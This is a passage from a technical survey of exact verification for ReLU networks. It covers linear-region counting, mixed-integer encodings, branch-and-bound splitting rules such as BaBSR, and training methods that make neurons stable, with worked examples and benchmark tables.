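A follow-up paper, *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018), estimates the count by sampling. Its program adds random parity constraints, such as "an odd number of these neurons must be active", until no activation patterns remain. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns, so the number of constraints needed indicates how many patterns there were. On networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting.

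They also use the trained weights to derive an upper bound in which only unstable neurons can divide a region. For the networks with 21 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, this bound closed 98.3% of the gap between the earlier upper bound and the exact count. Where both layers had at least four neurons, it closed less than 4%. The test covered the full range of pixel values rather than the small box of a robustness query.

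Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one linear piece. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can approximate the count to within an exponential factor. A verifier doesn't need the count, so these results do not by themselves limit verification.

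Stargalla and colleagues also found six different definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which makes published counts hard to compare. In one of their examples, a network with six ReLUs has seven activation regions. Two of these have no area, and the function the network computes has only three linear pieces.

For somewhat larger networks there are estimates. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports averages over five random seeds for networks of width 128:

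| Depth | Estimated regions | Theoretical upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,399 | 6.6 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 6,136 | 5.4 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 7,063 | 4.4 × 10^15 |

From depth 2 to depth 4, the upper bound grew by a factor of 66 million, and the estimate by a factor of 1.6.

### The average over random weights

Hanin and Rolnick explain why typical counts are so much lower than the maximum. Their theorem concerns a network with N neurons, d inputs and random weights. It excludes convolutional networks, because it requires that no two connections share a weight. A neuron's bias is the constant it adds to its weighted sum. The theorem makes four assumptions:

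- The weights have a joint probability density.
- The biases still have a probability density when all the weights are fixed.
- The neurons' gradients are not too large. For some constant A and every m, the average of the m-th power of a gradient's length is at most A^m.
- The biases are not too concentrated. For some constant B, the joint density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, is at most B^k.

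There are then constants T and s, which depend only on A and B, such that every cube with sides longer than s satisfies

(expected number of regions in the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (TN)^d / d!

if N is at least d. If N is smaller than d, the bound is 2^N.

Depth does not appear in the formula. It could affect the result through A, but with standard random initialisation and sufficiently wide layers of equal width, A depends on depth only through the ratio of depth to width.

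The case of one input helps explain why the input dimension is the exponent. A new region begins wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. Many crossings would require the pre-activation to swing back and forth around exactly that level, which is unlikely with moderate gradients and a random bias. Each neuron therefore switches only a bounded number of times per unit of length on average, so N neurons create a number of regions proportional to N.

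With d inputs, the proof relies on counting corners instead. A typical corner of a region is a point where d neurons all have pre-activation zero. There are C(N, d), or roughly N^d/d!, ways to choose those neurons, and each choice produces a bounded number of corners per unit of volume on average. Every region in the cube has at least one corner, and each corner belongs to at most 2^d regions. The average number of regions is therefore at most c^d · N^d/d! for some constant c.

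This bound does not rule out the tent map's high region count, because the map's slope is 2^k after k copies and no constant A works for every depth. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that such high counts are not confined to isolated choices of weights, since a small enough change in the weights never reduces the number of linear regions. Random initialisation therefore has some chance of producing these counts, but the researchers acknowledged that the probability may be very small.

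The theorem applies to trained networks only if the constants A and B stay moderate during training, which Hanin and Rolnick did not prove. They tested it by counting regions exactly along lines and planes through the input space. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons, their estimate is about 96 regions on a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. Over 20 passes through the MNIST training data, the number of regions in a plane fell slightly and then recovered. Randomising some of the labels, which forces a network to memorise them, raised the number only slightly. Networks that memorised random labels for random points in the plane gained more regions, but the number never exceeded a small multiple of its initial value.

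Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, replace the upper bound with an explicit estimate of the average along a line. With all variances set to 1, a neuron switches between −1 and 1 on average 0.5 times in the first layer, 0.33 times in the second, and 0.23 times in the third. A single layer of 192 neurons therefore divides this interval into 97 pieces on average. In simulations, three layers of 64 neurons produced an average of 68.7 pieces, compared with a predicted 69.1. Over the whole line, the formula gives an average of one switch per neuron in every layer, so depth moves the switches without changing their average number.

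They also measured the effect of training on networks with two layers of 64 neurons, using a medical dataset with 30 features per tumour. After training, straight lines between two tumours of the same class crossed 22% to 24% fewer switches than before, while lines between a benign and a malignant tumour crossed 19% more. This held in all 50 combinations of data split and random seed, although all of them used the same dataset.

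### Images and small boxes

For networks with few inputs, the average number of activation regions is far below the worst case. With random weights, a network the size of the ACAS Xu ones, with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, would have about 300^5/5!, or 20 billion, regions instead of 2^300. Reluplex needed far fewer than 20 billion splits on the ACAS Xu networks.

The same formula offers little help for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With 1,000 neurons, 1,000^784/784! is about 10^421, which is more than the 2^1,000 (about 10^301) conceivable patterns, so the formula gives no tighter limit. With 10,000 neurons it improves on 2^10,000, which is about 10^3,010, but still allows more than 10^1,200 regions. This is consistent with the experiments on lines and planes, which show that a two-dimensional slice contains few regions, because the full space has 782 more dimensions.

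A robustness query concerns only the regions that meet a small box, and the total number of regions is a poor guide to how many do. Hanin and Rolnick point out that multiplying every bias by the same positive number scales the whole pattern of regions without changing the total. Pascanu and colleagues had already shown that one can shrink and shift any arrangement of hyperplanes until all its regions meet a given ball. A small radius therefore does not by itself guarantee that the box meets few regions.

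The average-case theorem does not settle the matter either, because it holds only for cubes above a certain size. In a small cube, the corners that the proof counts are mostly the cube's own 2^d corners, which are counted separately even if they all lie in the same region. For an MNIST image, where d = 784, the resulting bound is at least 2^784 however small the cube is. Yet almost every input lies in the interior of a region, so a small enough cube around it meets only that region.

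The number U of unstable neurons limits how many regions the box can contain. If they are all in one layer, the box contains at most R(U, d) regions. With five inputs and 100 unstable neurons, that is 79 million instead of 2^100. With 784 inputs, the hyperplane formula improves on 2^U only when U exceeds 784. For image classifiers, geometry therefore limits the number of patterns much less, and a verifier benefits more from having few unstable neurons.

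*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) studies how activation regions fit together, and bounds the maximum number of steps between neighbouring regions needed to get from one region to another. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) aims to reduce the number of regions so that optimisation problems containing a trained network become easier to solve.

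## 2017 to 2020: mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound

A verifier can give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver instead of visiting activation regions one at a time. The solver minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Companies had long used these solvers for tasks such as scheduling, and by 2017 several research groups were applying them to ReLU networks.

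### One 0/1 variable per unstable neuron

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation t, output z, and known limits l below zero and u above it. The encoding adds a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u·a, and z ≤ t − l(1 − a).

- If a = 0, then z ≤ u·a leaves only z = 0, and z ≥ t requires t ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes z ≤ t − l, which holds anyway because t is never below l.
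- If a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ t. Together with z ≥ t this gives z = t, and z ≥ 0 requires t ≥ 0. The inequality z ≤ u·a becomes z ≤ u, which holds anyway.

A stable neuron needs no 0/1 variable, because z = t or z = 0 describes it completely.

In the three-neuron network at r = 1, the first neuron is stable and the other two have limits −2 and 2. With P and Q for their outputs, the solver has to minimise

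x1 + 1.5 − P − Q

over all x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, subject to these conditions:

| Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|
| P ≥ 0 | Q ≥ 0 |
| P ≥ x1 + x2 | Q ≥ x1 − x2 |
| P ≤ 2a | Q ≤ 2b |
| P ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a) | Q ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − b) |
| a is 0 or 1 | b is 0 or 1 |

The minimum is 0.5. To find it, the solver first lets a and b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. With a = b = 1/2, both neurons can output 1 at the origin, and the linear program's minimum is −0.5.

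This number equals the triangle bound because allowing a to be fractional gives the same upper limit on the output z. For a given a, z can be as large as the smaller of u·a and t − l(1 − a). That limit is largest where the two are equal, at a = (t − l)/(u − l), and its value there is u(t − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* gives this derivation.

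An encoding can be tighter than the triangle if it also uses the fact that t is a weighted sum of other variables, because the limits on those variables can rule out further combinations of values. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) presents an encoding that makes full use of this fact. It still has one 0/1 variable per neuron but needs exponentially many inequalities.

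### What loose limits cost

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, however loose. Suppose the only known limits on both pre-activations in the example were −M and M. The true minimum would still be 0.5, but the relaxed minimum would be 1.5 − M, which is −0.5 for M = 2 and −98.5 for M = 100. The solver would start much further from a proof. The encoding also needs an unnecessary 0/1 variable for every stable neuron whose limits are too loose to show that it is stable.

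Very large limits can even produce wrong answers. Solvers accept a value of a that is within a small tolerance of a whole number. If u is a million and a is 0.000001, a supposedly inactive neuron can output 1. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found that several encodings returned false counterexamples on the network that predicts vehicle collisions because of such large limits. These encodings stopped at the first solution with a margin of zero. Making the solver keep minimising the margin until it became negative avoided the errors.

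Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much good limits help. They verified an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at r = 0.1, then removed one feature of their method at a time. A node is one subproblem in the solver's search and requires solving one linear program.

| Version | Mean time per image | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|
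| Full method | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for all limits, without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
| Limits valid for all possible images, not just those in the box | 58 s | 650 |
| −M and M instead of l and u, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The third row excludes an hour of computation that the verifier performs only once per network. In the last row, computing the limits took 4,465 of the 4,598 seconds.

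### Progressive bound tightening

Tjeng and colleagues compute limits layer by layer and spend effort on a neuron only while it could still turn out to be stable:

1. Compute an upper and a lower limit with interval arithmetic. If the upper limit is at most zero or the lower limit is at least zero, the neuron is stable and the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, find a better upper limit with a linear program that contains the triangles of all earlier neurons. Stop if it is at most zero.
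3. Find a better lower limit in the same way. Stop if it is at least zero.
4. If the neuron may still be unstable, give it a 0/1 variable and use the best limits found.

Stopping the bound computation once a neuron is known to be stable doesn't weaken the encoding, because the encoding doesn't use that neuron's exact bounds. The first hidden layer never needs linear programs, because the inputs vary independently and interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds.

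Suppose again that the margin f of the three-neuron network feeds a further ReLU. At r = 0.7, interval arithmetic bounds f between −2 and 2.2, so the neuron could be active or inactive. The linear program raises the lower limit to 0.1, which shows that the neuron is active and needs no 0/1 variable. At r = 1, the linear program gives a lower limit of only −0.5, so the neuron gets a 0/1 variable even though it is stable. Solving a separate mixed-integer problem for this neuron would give the true lower limit, 0.5. That can take exponential time in deep layers, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that the verifier can stop the solver at any time and use the best limit proved so far.

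### What the mixed-integer verifier decided

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave the solver up to 20 minutes per image. In the table, "adversarial" means the developers trained the network on adversarial examples, and "certified" means they trained it to lower a provable bound on its worst-case error.

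| Network | Training | r | Mean number of unstable neurons | Mean time | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 400 ReLUs | adversarial | 0.1 | 55 | 3.7 s | none |
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs | certified | 0.1 | 298 | 312 s | 16.45% |
| MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs | certified | 0.1 | 121 | 3.5 s | none |
| MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs | adversarial | 0.1 | 546 | 136 s | 3.00% |
| MNIST, 48,064 ReLUs | certified | 0.1 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
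| CIFAR-10, 6,244 ReLUs | certified | 2/255 | 371 | 22 s | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 ReLUs | certified | 8/255 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.31% |

The total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has more than four times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long. The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain the differences in time either. Before the search began, the limits on the scores ruled out several of the nine rival labels on most of these networks, but none on the network with 500 ReLUs.

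Verifying the largest network is less impressive than its size suggests, because the network misclassifies 73% of the unaltered test images, and each of those is a counterexample that requires no search.

For the certified MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the solver needed no case split on more than 95% of the images, so good limits were usually enough. The remaining images can be far harder. On the adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs, the median number of branch-and-bound nodes was zero and the maximum was 103,481.

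Exact verification also showed how many vulnerable images attacks miss. Tjeng and colleagues raised r to 0.4 and tested a network trained for that radius. A gradient attack produced errors on 39.22% of the test images, counting those the network already misclassified. The verifier, which gave a definite result for every image, showed that the true figure was 48.98%.

On small MNIST networks with two or three layers of 20 neurons, the verifier found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper, so differences in hardware may explain some of the speedup. Verifying the certified network with 4,804 ReLUs took ten times as long with the open-source solver GLPK as with the commercial solver Gurobi, and GLPK left almost 4% of the images undecided.

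The exact verifier did not always outperform incomplete ones. On the network with 500 ReLUs, an incomplete verifier designed for that kind of training proved robustness for 372 images on which the exact verifier ran out of time. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) later judged, in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, that verifiers using a single mixed-integer encoding often fail to compute sound bounds in a reasonable time. One remedy is to change the network. Xiao and colleagues trained for stable neurons, which made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster after the speedup from setting many weights to zero.

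### Branch-and-bound

Mixed-integer solvers search by branch-and-bound, a method that Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of it. In its general form, the method starts with the whole problem as its only subproblem and repeats these steps:

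1. Pick a subproblem, for example the one with the lowest bound.
2. Split it in two.
3. For each half, compute a lower bound on the margin, and run the network on one or more inputs from that half.
4. If one of these inputs has a margin of zero or less, report it as a counterexample and stop.
5. Discard any half whose lower bound is positive, and keep the others as new subproblems.
6. If no subproblems remain, the network is robust. Otherwise, return to step 1.

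On the three-neuron network at r = 1, branch-and-bound with the triangle relaxation proceeds as follows if it splits on the second neuron first:

| Neurons fixed so far | Lower bound | An input that gives this bound | True margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| second active | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| second inactive | −0.5 | (−1, −1) | 0.5 |
| second and third, in each of the four combinations | 0.5 | a point on the edge of the box | 0.5 |

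The first split doesn't help. It makes the second neuron's output exact, but the third neuron has pre-activation 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its triangle relaxation still allows an output of 1 there. The verifier can't discard anything until after the second round of splits. By then it has solved seven linear programs, while enumerating the four patterns takes only four.

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale if we combine k copies of this network, each with its own two inputs, by adding their margins and adjusting the constant so that the smallest total is again 0.5. Each copy in which the verifier has not yet fixed both unstable neurons lowers the bound by 1. The bound therefore stays at −0.5 or below until all 2k neurons are fixed, and the tree grows to its full 2^(2k) leaves before the verifier can discard any subproblem. With ten copies, that means 1,048,576 leaves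 and about two million linear programs, whereas checking the copies separately would take 40 leaves in total.

The performance of branch-and-bound therefore depends on the quality of its bounds and splits, and Bunel and colleagues distinguish solvers by these two components. The table includes ReluVal and Neurify, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, and four variants from the papers by Bunel and colleagues.

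| Solver | How it bounds | What it splits | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z ≤ u for each neuron | neurons | those it has repaired often |
| Planet | triangles, built once | neurons | no rule |
| ReluVal | intervals whose ends are linear functions of the input | inputs | gradients |
| Neurify | linear programs | neurons | gradients |
| BaB | triangles, with all limits recomputed after each split | inputs | the longest side of the box |
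| BaBSB | as BaB | inputs | estimated gain in the bound |
| reluBaB | as BaB | neurons | the first undecided neuron |
| BaBSR | triangles, with cheaply computed limits | neurons | estimated gain in the bound |

According to *Fast and Complete* (2020), a linear program over the triangles was a typical way to bound subproblems. Later solvers moved the bounding to graphics processors.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

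A verifier that splits an input cuts the input box in half along one coordinate. Both halves are still boxes, and the smaller range can tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer. Splitting a neuron lets the verifier represent that neuron exactly but may leave the bounds in earlier layers unchanged.

In the example at r = 1, halving the range of x1 raises the bound from −0.5 to −1/6 in both halves. Halving the range of x2 as well raises it to 0 in all four quarters, which is still not a proof. Halving x1 once more makes all eight bounds positive. The proof takes 15 linear programs instead of seven.

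Neuron splits end after at most U levels, one for each unstable neuron. Input splits have no such limit, and the computation they require depends heavily on the input dimension. Halving every side of a box produces 32 boxes for five inputs and 2^784 for an MNIST image.

On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, BaBSB decided 98.40% within one hour per property. Reluplex decided 79.26% within two hours, though it used a slower linear programming solver. BaBSB's gain came mainly from recomputing the limits after each split and from choosing the input well, which cut the number of subproblems by a factor of ten compared with BaB. Splitting inputs contributed less, since BaB did only slightly better than reluBaB. Each subproblem took BaBSB 1.8 seconds, against 0.3 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but BaBSB needed far fewer of them.

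*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports the opposite on MNIST images. BaBSB fell far behind the mixed-integer solver even on easy properties, and BaBSR outperformed both. But splitting neurons was not enough by itself, since reluBaB, Planet, Reluplex and Neurify solved none of these easy properties within 100 seconds. reluBaB was slow because it recomputed every bound with linear programs.

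Input splitting doesn't always work best when the input dimension is low, either. The same paper tests networks that have 5 to 25 inputs and consist of two identical halves. Each network subtracts one half's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so its output always equals that constant. The two methods that split inputs did worst on these networks, and the mixed-integer solver did best.

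### The BaBSR score

An image classifier can have thousands of unstable neurons, so the verifier needs a fast way to choose which one to split. The most thorough method, strong branching, tries splitting each candidate neuron, computes bounds for the two resulting subproblems, and keeps the split that improves the bounds most. Lu and Kumar (2019) call this computationally prohibitive in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*.

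BaBSR estimates the improvement instead. Working backwards from the output, the verifier computes the factor c by which each neuron's output enters the lower bound on the margin. A split on that neuron then changes the bound in two ways that are easy to calculate:

- **Triangle.** If c is negative, the bound assumes the highest output that the triangle allows. At t = 0 this is −ul/(u − l) instead of 0, which lowers the bound by |c| times that amount. A split removes this loss. If c is positive, the bound uses a line through the origin, and there is no loss to remove.
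- **Bias.** Let b be the neuron's bias and s = u/(u − l) the slope of the relaxation. Before the split, the bias contributes csb to the bound. Afterwards it contributes cb in the active half and nothing in the inactive half. The score uses the less favourable of the two changes, c(1 − s)b and −csb.

The score is the absolute value of the sum of the two parts, and the verifier splits the neuron with the largest score. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all neurons.

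In the example, both unstable neurons have c = −1, b = 0, l = −2 and u = 2, so each scores 1. That improvement would raise the bound from −0.5 to 0.5, but the actual improvement is zero. Fixing the second neuron as active removes a loss of 1 but also adds the term −(x1 + x2)/2 to the bound, which lowers it by 1 at the corner (1, 1). BaBSR ignores such changes in earlier layers because computing them would take up to two further backward passes per neuron. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* justifies this by observing that the two parts of the score usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes.

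The paper also describes where the score fails. Splits in convolutional layers with very few non-zero weights often achieve little, so BaBSR avoids the sparsest layer until the other scores are small. If all scores are close to zero, they are a poor guide to the best split, and the paper recommends another rule, such as choosing at random. The score is also unreliable when neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, as in the networks with two identical halves, because fixing one neuron then changes the limits of many others.

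BaBSR nevertheless beat the mixed-integer solver on most MNIST properties. On a network with 4,804 ReLUs, it was clearly faster throughout. On one with 1,226 ReLUs, the mixed-integer solver did slightly better on the hardest properties. The paper suggests that the score's estimates become less accurate after many splits. On the larger network, each linear program takes over five seconds, so the search may time out before making that many splits.

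Lu and Kumar found a similar crossover on a CIFAR-10 network. On properties that BaBSR solves within 800 seconds, BaBSR averaged 545 seconds and the mixed-integer solver 1,499. On properties that take BaBSR more than 2,400 seconds, they averaged 3,128 and 2,251. But Lu and Kumar grouped the properties by BaBSR's solving time, which favours BaBSR in the easy group and counts against it in the hard one. They also observed that a few poor branching choices early in the search can greatly enlarge the tree, and they trained a neural network to imitate strong branching, which roughly halved the number of splits.

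BaBSR remains in use. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* how a newer rule, FSB, uses BaBSR to shortlist candidates and then tries each one. They also compared BaBSR with a newer rule in Marabou, with a 30-minute limit per property. On an MNIST network with 20 layers of 20 neurons, BaBSR solved 183 of 500 properties and the newer rule solved 130. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, BaBSR solved 370 and the newer rule solved 405.

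## From 2018: training networks whose neurons are stable

The running time of branch-and-bound depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons, which depends on the network's weights. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues proposed an approach they call co-design, in which the developer trains a network to be accurate, robust and easy to verify, and then passes it to an ordinary exact verifier.

### A penalty on each neuron's limits

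Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Xiao and colleagues add a term to the loss for every ReLU neuron. If l and u are the neuron's lower and upper limits in the box around a training image, the term is

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The product u·l is positive if both limits have the same sign, which makes the neuron stable, and negative if they have opposite signs. With limits of 1 and 3, the term is about −1. With −1 and 1 it is 0, and with −2 and 2 it is about 1.

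A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the signs agree, but its value would jump at zero and stay constant everywhere else, so it would provide no direction for adjusting the weights during training. The tanh smooths out the jump but still flattens at both ends. Its slope at u·l = −4 is about a hundredth of its slope at u·l = −1, so the penalty does little for neurons that are far from stable.

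The limits have to be recomputed throughout training, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications. Its limits can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty applies to every unstable neuron and to some stable ones.

Xiao and colleagues also use a tighter version of interval arithmetic. Suppose an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons with pre-activations x + 2 and 2 − x, and the next layer adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. Since both neurons are always active, the tighter version adds the formulas instead of the ranges, and finds that the sum is always 4. The tighter version takes more memory and time, so they used plain interval arithmetic for their larger networks. But with looser limits, the penalty can fail to reduce the number of unstable neurons. On MNIST at r = 0.2, a small network trained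 with the penalty and plain interval arithmetic had 217 unstable neurons on average, compared with 198 without the penalty.

### Sparse weights and stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues also made the weights sparse, with many equal to zero, because this leaves fewer variables in the verifier's linear programs. They used l1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and then set all weights below 0.001 in absolute value to zero. ReLU pruning then replaces a neuron's ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate the neuron, and with the identity function if fewer than 10% leave it inactive.

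The table shows the effect of adding these steps one at a time for MNIST at r = 0.1, using the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Mean unstable neurons | Proved robust | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 1,517.9 | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + l1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505.3 | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 502.7 | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
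| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278.2 | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 101.0 | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. The drop in mean time from 2,970 to 22 seconds partly reflects the shorter limit, because the means include timeouts. The increase in the share of images proved robust is more convincing, since the limit for the first network was 30 times as long.

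l1 regularisation also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons, so the first improvement isn't due to sparsity alone. Setting small weights to zero shows the effect of sparsity more clearly, because it nearly halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged. The stability penalty then cut the solving time by a factor of 13 at this radius, and by less at larger radii.

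| r | Mean unstable neurons, without and with the penalty | Solving time | Solving time plus time to build the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 278.2 and 101.0 | 6.43 s and 0.49 s | 16.0 s and 5.5 s |
| 0.2 | 198.3 and 108.4 | 9.41 s and 1.13 s | 16.6 s and 5.6 s |
| 0.3 | 160.9 and 101.5 | 11.80 s and 2.78 s | 16.9 s and 7.1 s |

The reported speedup of 4 to 13 times counts only solving time. It falls to between 2.4 and 3 times when the time to build the problem is also counted, which includes computing the neurons' limits with linear programs.

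A heavier penalty leaves fewer neurons unstable. In one comparison at r = 0.1, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without the penalty, and solving was 65 times faster, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by one percentage point.

### Replacing neurons with linear functions

Another approach is to remove the ReLU from some of the unstable neurons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, start with an adversarially trained network and rank its neurons by the number of images on which each is unstable and by how much each matters to the network's output, judged for example by the size of its gradient. They look for neurons that are often unstable but matter little, and replace the ReLU of each with a linear function *at* + *b*, where *t* is the pre-activation. Further training then adjusts *a* and *b*. Pruning a neuron is the special case in which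 *a* and *b* are both zero.

The three-neuron network from earlier shows what this can achieve. Its margin is x1 + 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) as long as r is below 3. Replacing the first of these ReLUs with half its pre-activation changes the margin to

1.5 + (x1 − x2)/2 − ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1.5 − |x1 − x2|/2.

Only one unstable neuron remains. The smallest margin is still 1.5 − r, and the triangle relaxation now gives exactly this value without a case split. But the new network computes a different function. At (1.6, 1.6), the original margin is −0.1 and the new one is 1.5, so the two networks assign different labels.

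Chen and colleagues verified their networks with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses graphics processors to compute bounds. They had to extend it to handle layers that mix ReLUs and linear functions. Without certified training, a network with at least 17 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 32.30% at r = 8/255. Networks with too many unstable neurons did not fit into the 48 GB of graphics memory.

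Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, attribute the benefit mainly to tighter bounds, since a linear function needs no relaxation. They therefore choose neurons differently. Among the neurons most often unstable, they favour those with limits that are far apart and a large weight into the next layer, because these pass on the most uncertainty.

A stable neuron can be removed without changing the network's function. An always-inactive neuron can be deleted, while an always-active one outputs a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it can be folded into the next layer's weights. Removing a neuron that is stable for every valid input compresses the network permanently. If the neuron is stable only in one box, the smaller network is equivalent to the original only there, which is enough for a robustness query. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023)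 remove stable neurons this way before verification and arrange the rest as a simple sequence of layers that common verifiers can read.

### Training for consistent behaviour

The penalty of Xiao and colleagues depends on limits computed for one radius. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains networks without such limits. For each training image, the method searches the box for a second image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then trains the network to make the two sets of pre-activations more alike.

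Counting the neurons that have the same sign on both images would be ideal, but this count has no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues instead use the cosine similarity of each layer's pre-activations. The similarity is 1 when one image's pre-activations are a positive multiple of the other's. It is only a rough substitute for the count, since (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998 although the second neuron switches. The method also gives more weight to layers with few neurons and encourages the network to produce similar outputs for both images.

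Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks for r = 0.3 and checked 1,000 images at three radii with α,β-CROWN, allowing 120 seconds per image. The table compares their method with the stability penalty.

| Parameters | r | Stable neurons, penalty | Stable neurons, consistency | Proved robust, penalty | Proved robust, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 million | 0.1 | 68.0% | 84.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
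| 0.16 million | 0.2 | 25.2% | 64.5% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| 0.16 million | 0.3 | 2.4% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 60.1% |
| 1.9 million | 0.1 | 48.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| 1.9 million | 0.2 | 4.3% | 68.7% | 1.5% | 46.3% |
| 1.9 million | 0.3 | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same for both methods. The comparison may understate what the penalty can do, because Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.68% of the images robust at r = 0.3 using a different network and combining the penalty with sparse weights and ReLU pruning.

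The last row shows that a high share of stable neurons is not always enough for verification to succeed. More than half of the large network's neurons were stable, and 91.9% of the images withstood a gradient attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them.

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues also train networks for stability in *Training for Verification* (2024). One of their techniques, according to Liu and colleagues, shifts the biases of unstable neurons during training.

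### Certified training

Certified training lowers the provable bound on the worst-case error, which tends to make neurons stable as a side effect. When the bound comes from interval arithmetic, always-inactive neurons are especially helpful because they output exactly zero and pass no uncertainty to the next layer, while always-active neurons pass on their full range. Chen and colleagues note that many certified training methods increase the number of inactive neurons, which often reduces accuracy. Certified training can also take 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the data, compared with 100 to 200 for adversarial training.

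The size of the effect varies. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, one certified MNIST network had less than a quarter as many unstable neurons as its adversarially trained counterpart, but more than half of the neurons in a smaller certified network were unstable. Exact verifiers still time out on some networks of this kind.

The number of unstable neurons also depends on the query and the data. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies properties relating several runs of a network, reports averages between 17.2 and 406.2 unstable neurons out of 2,068, depending on the setting. A CIFAR network had significantly more unstable neurons than networks of similar depth for digits and traffic signs, and each split on the CIFAR network brought only a small improvement.

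### Does instability itself slow verification down?

Comparing differently trained networks cannot settle this, because training changes much more than stability. In Liu and colleagues' own results, one network was easier to verify than another despite having fewer stable neurons. At r = 0.2, one adversarially trained network had 66.1% stable neurons, and α,β-CROWN proved 71.3% of the images robust, taking 30.2 seconds per image on average. Another network with the same architecture but a different form of adversarial training had only 27.7% stable neurons, yet α,β-CROWN proved 85.6% of the images robust, taking 20.8 seconds on average.

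A better test changes the stability of the neurons and leaves the network's function alone. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built a tool for this called ReLUSplitter. It takes a stable neuron with pre-activation t, picks a value c between the neuron's limits, and replaces the neuron with three others:

- A = ReLU(p(t − c))
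- B = ReLU(q(c − t))
- ReLU(A/p − B/q + c)

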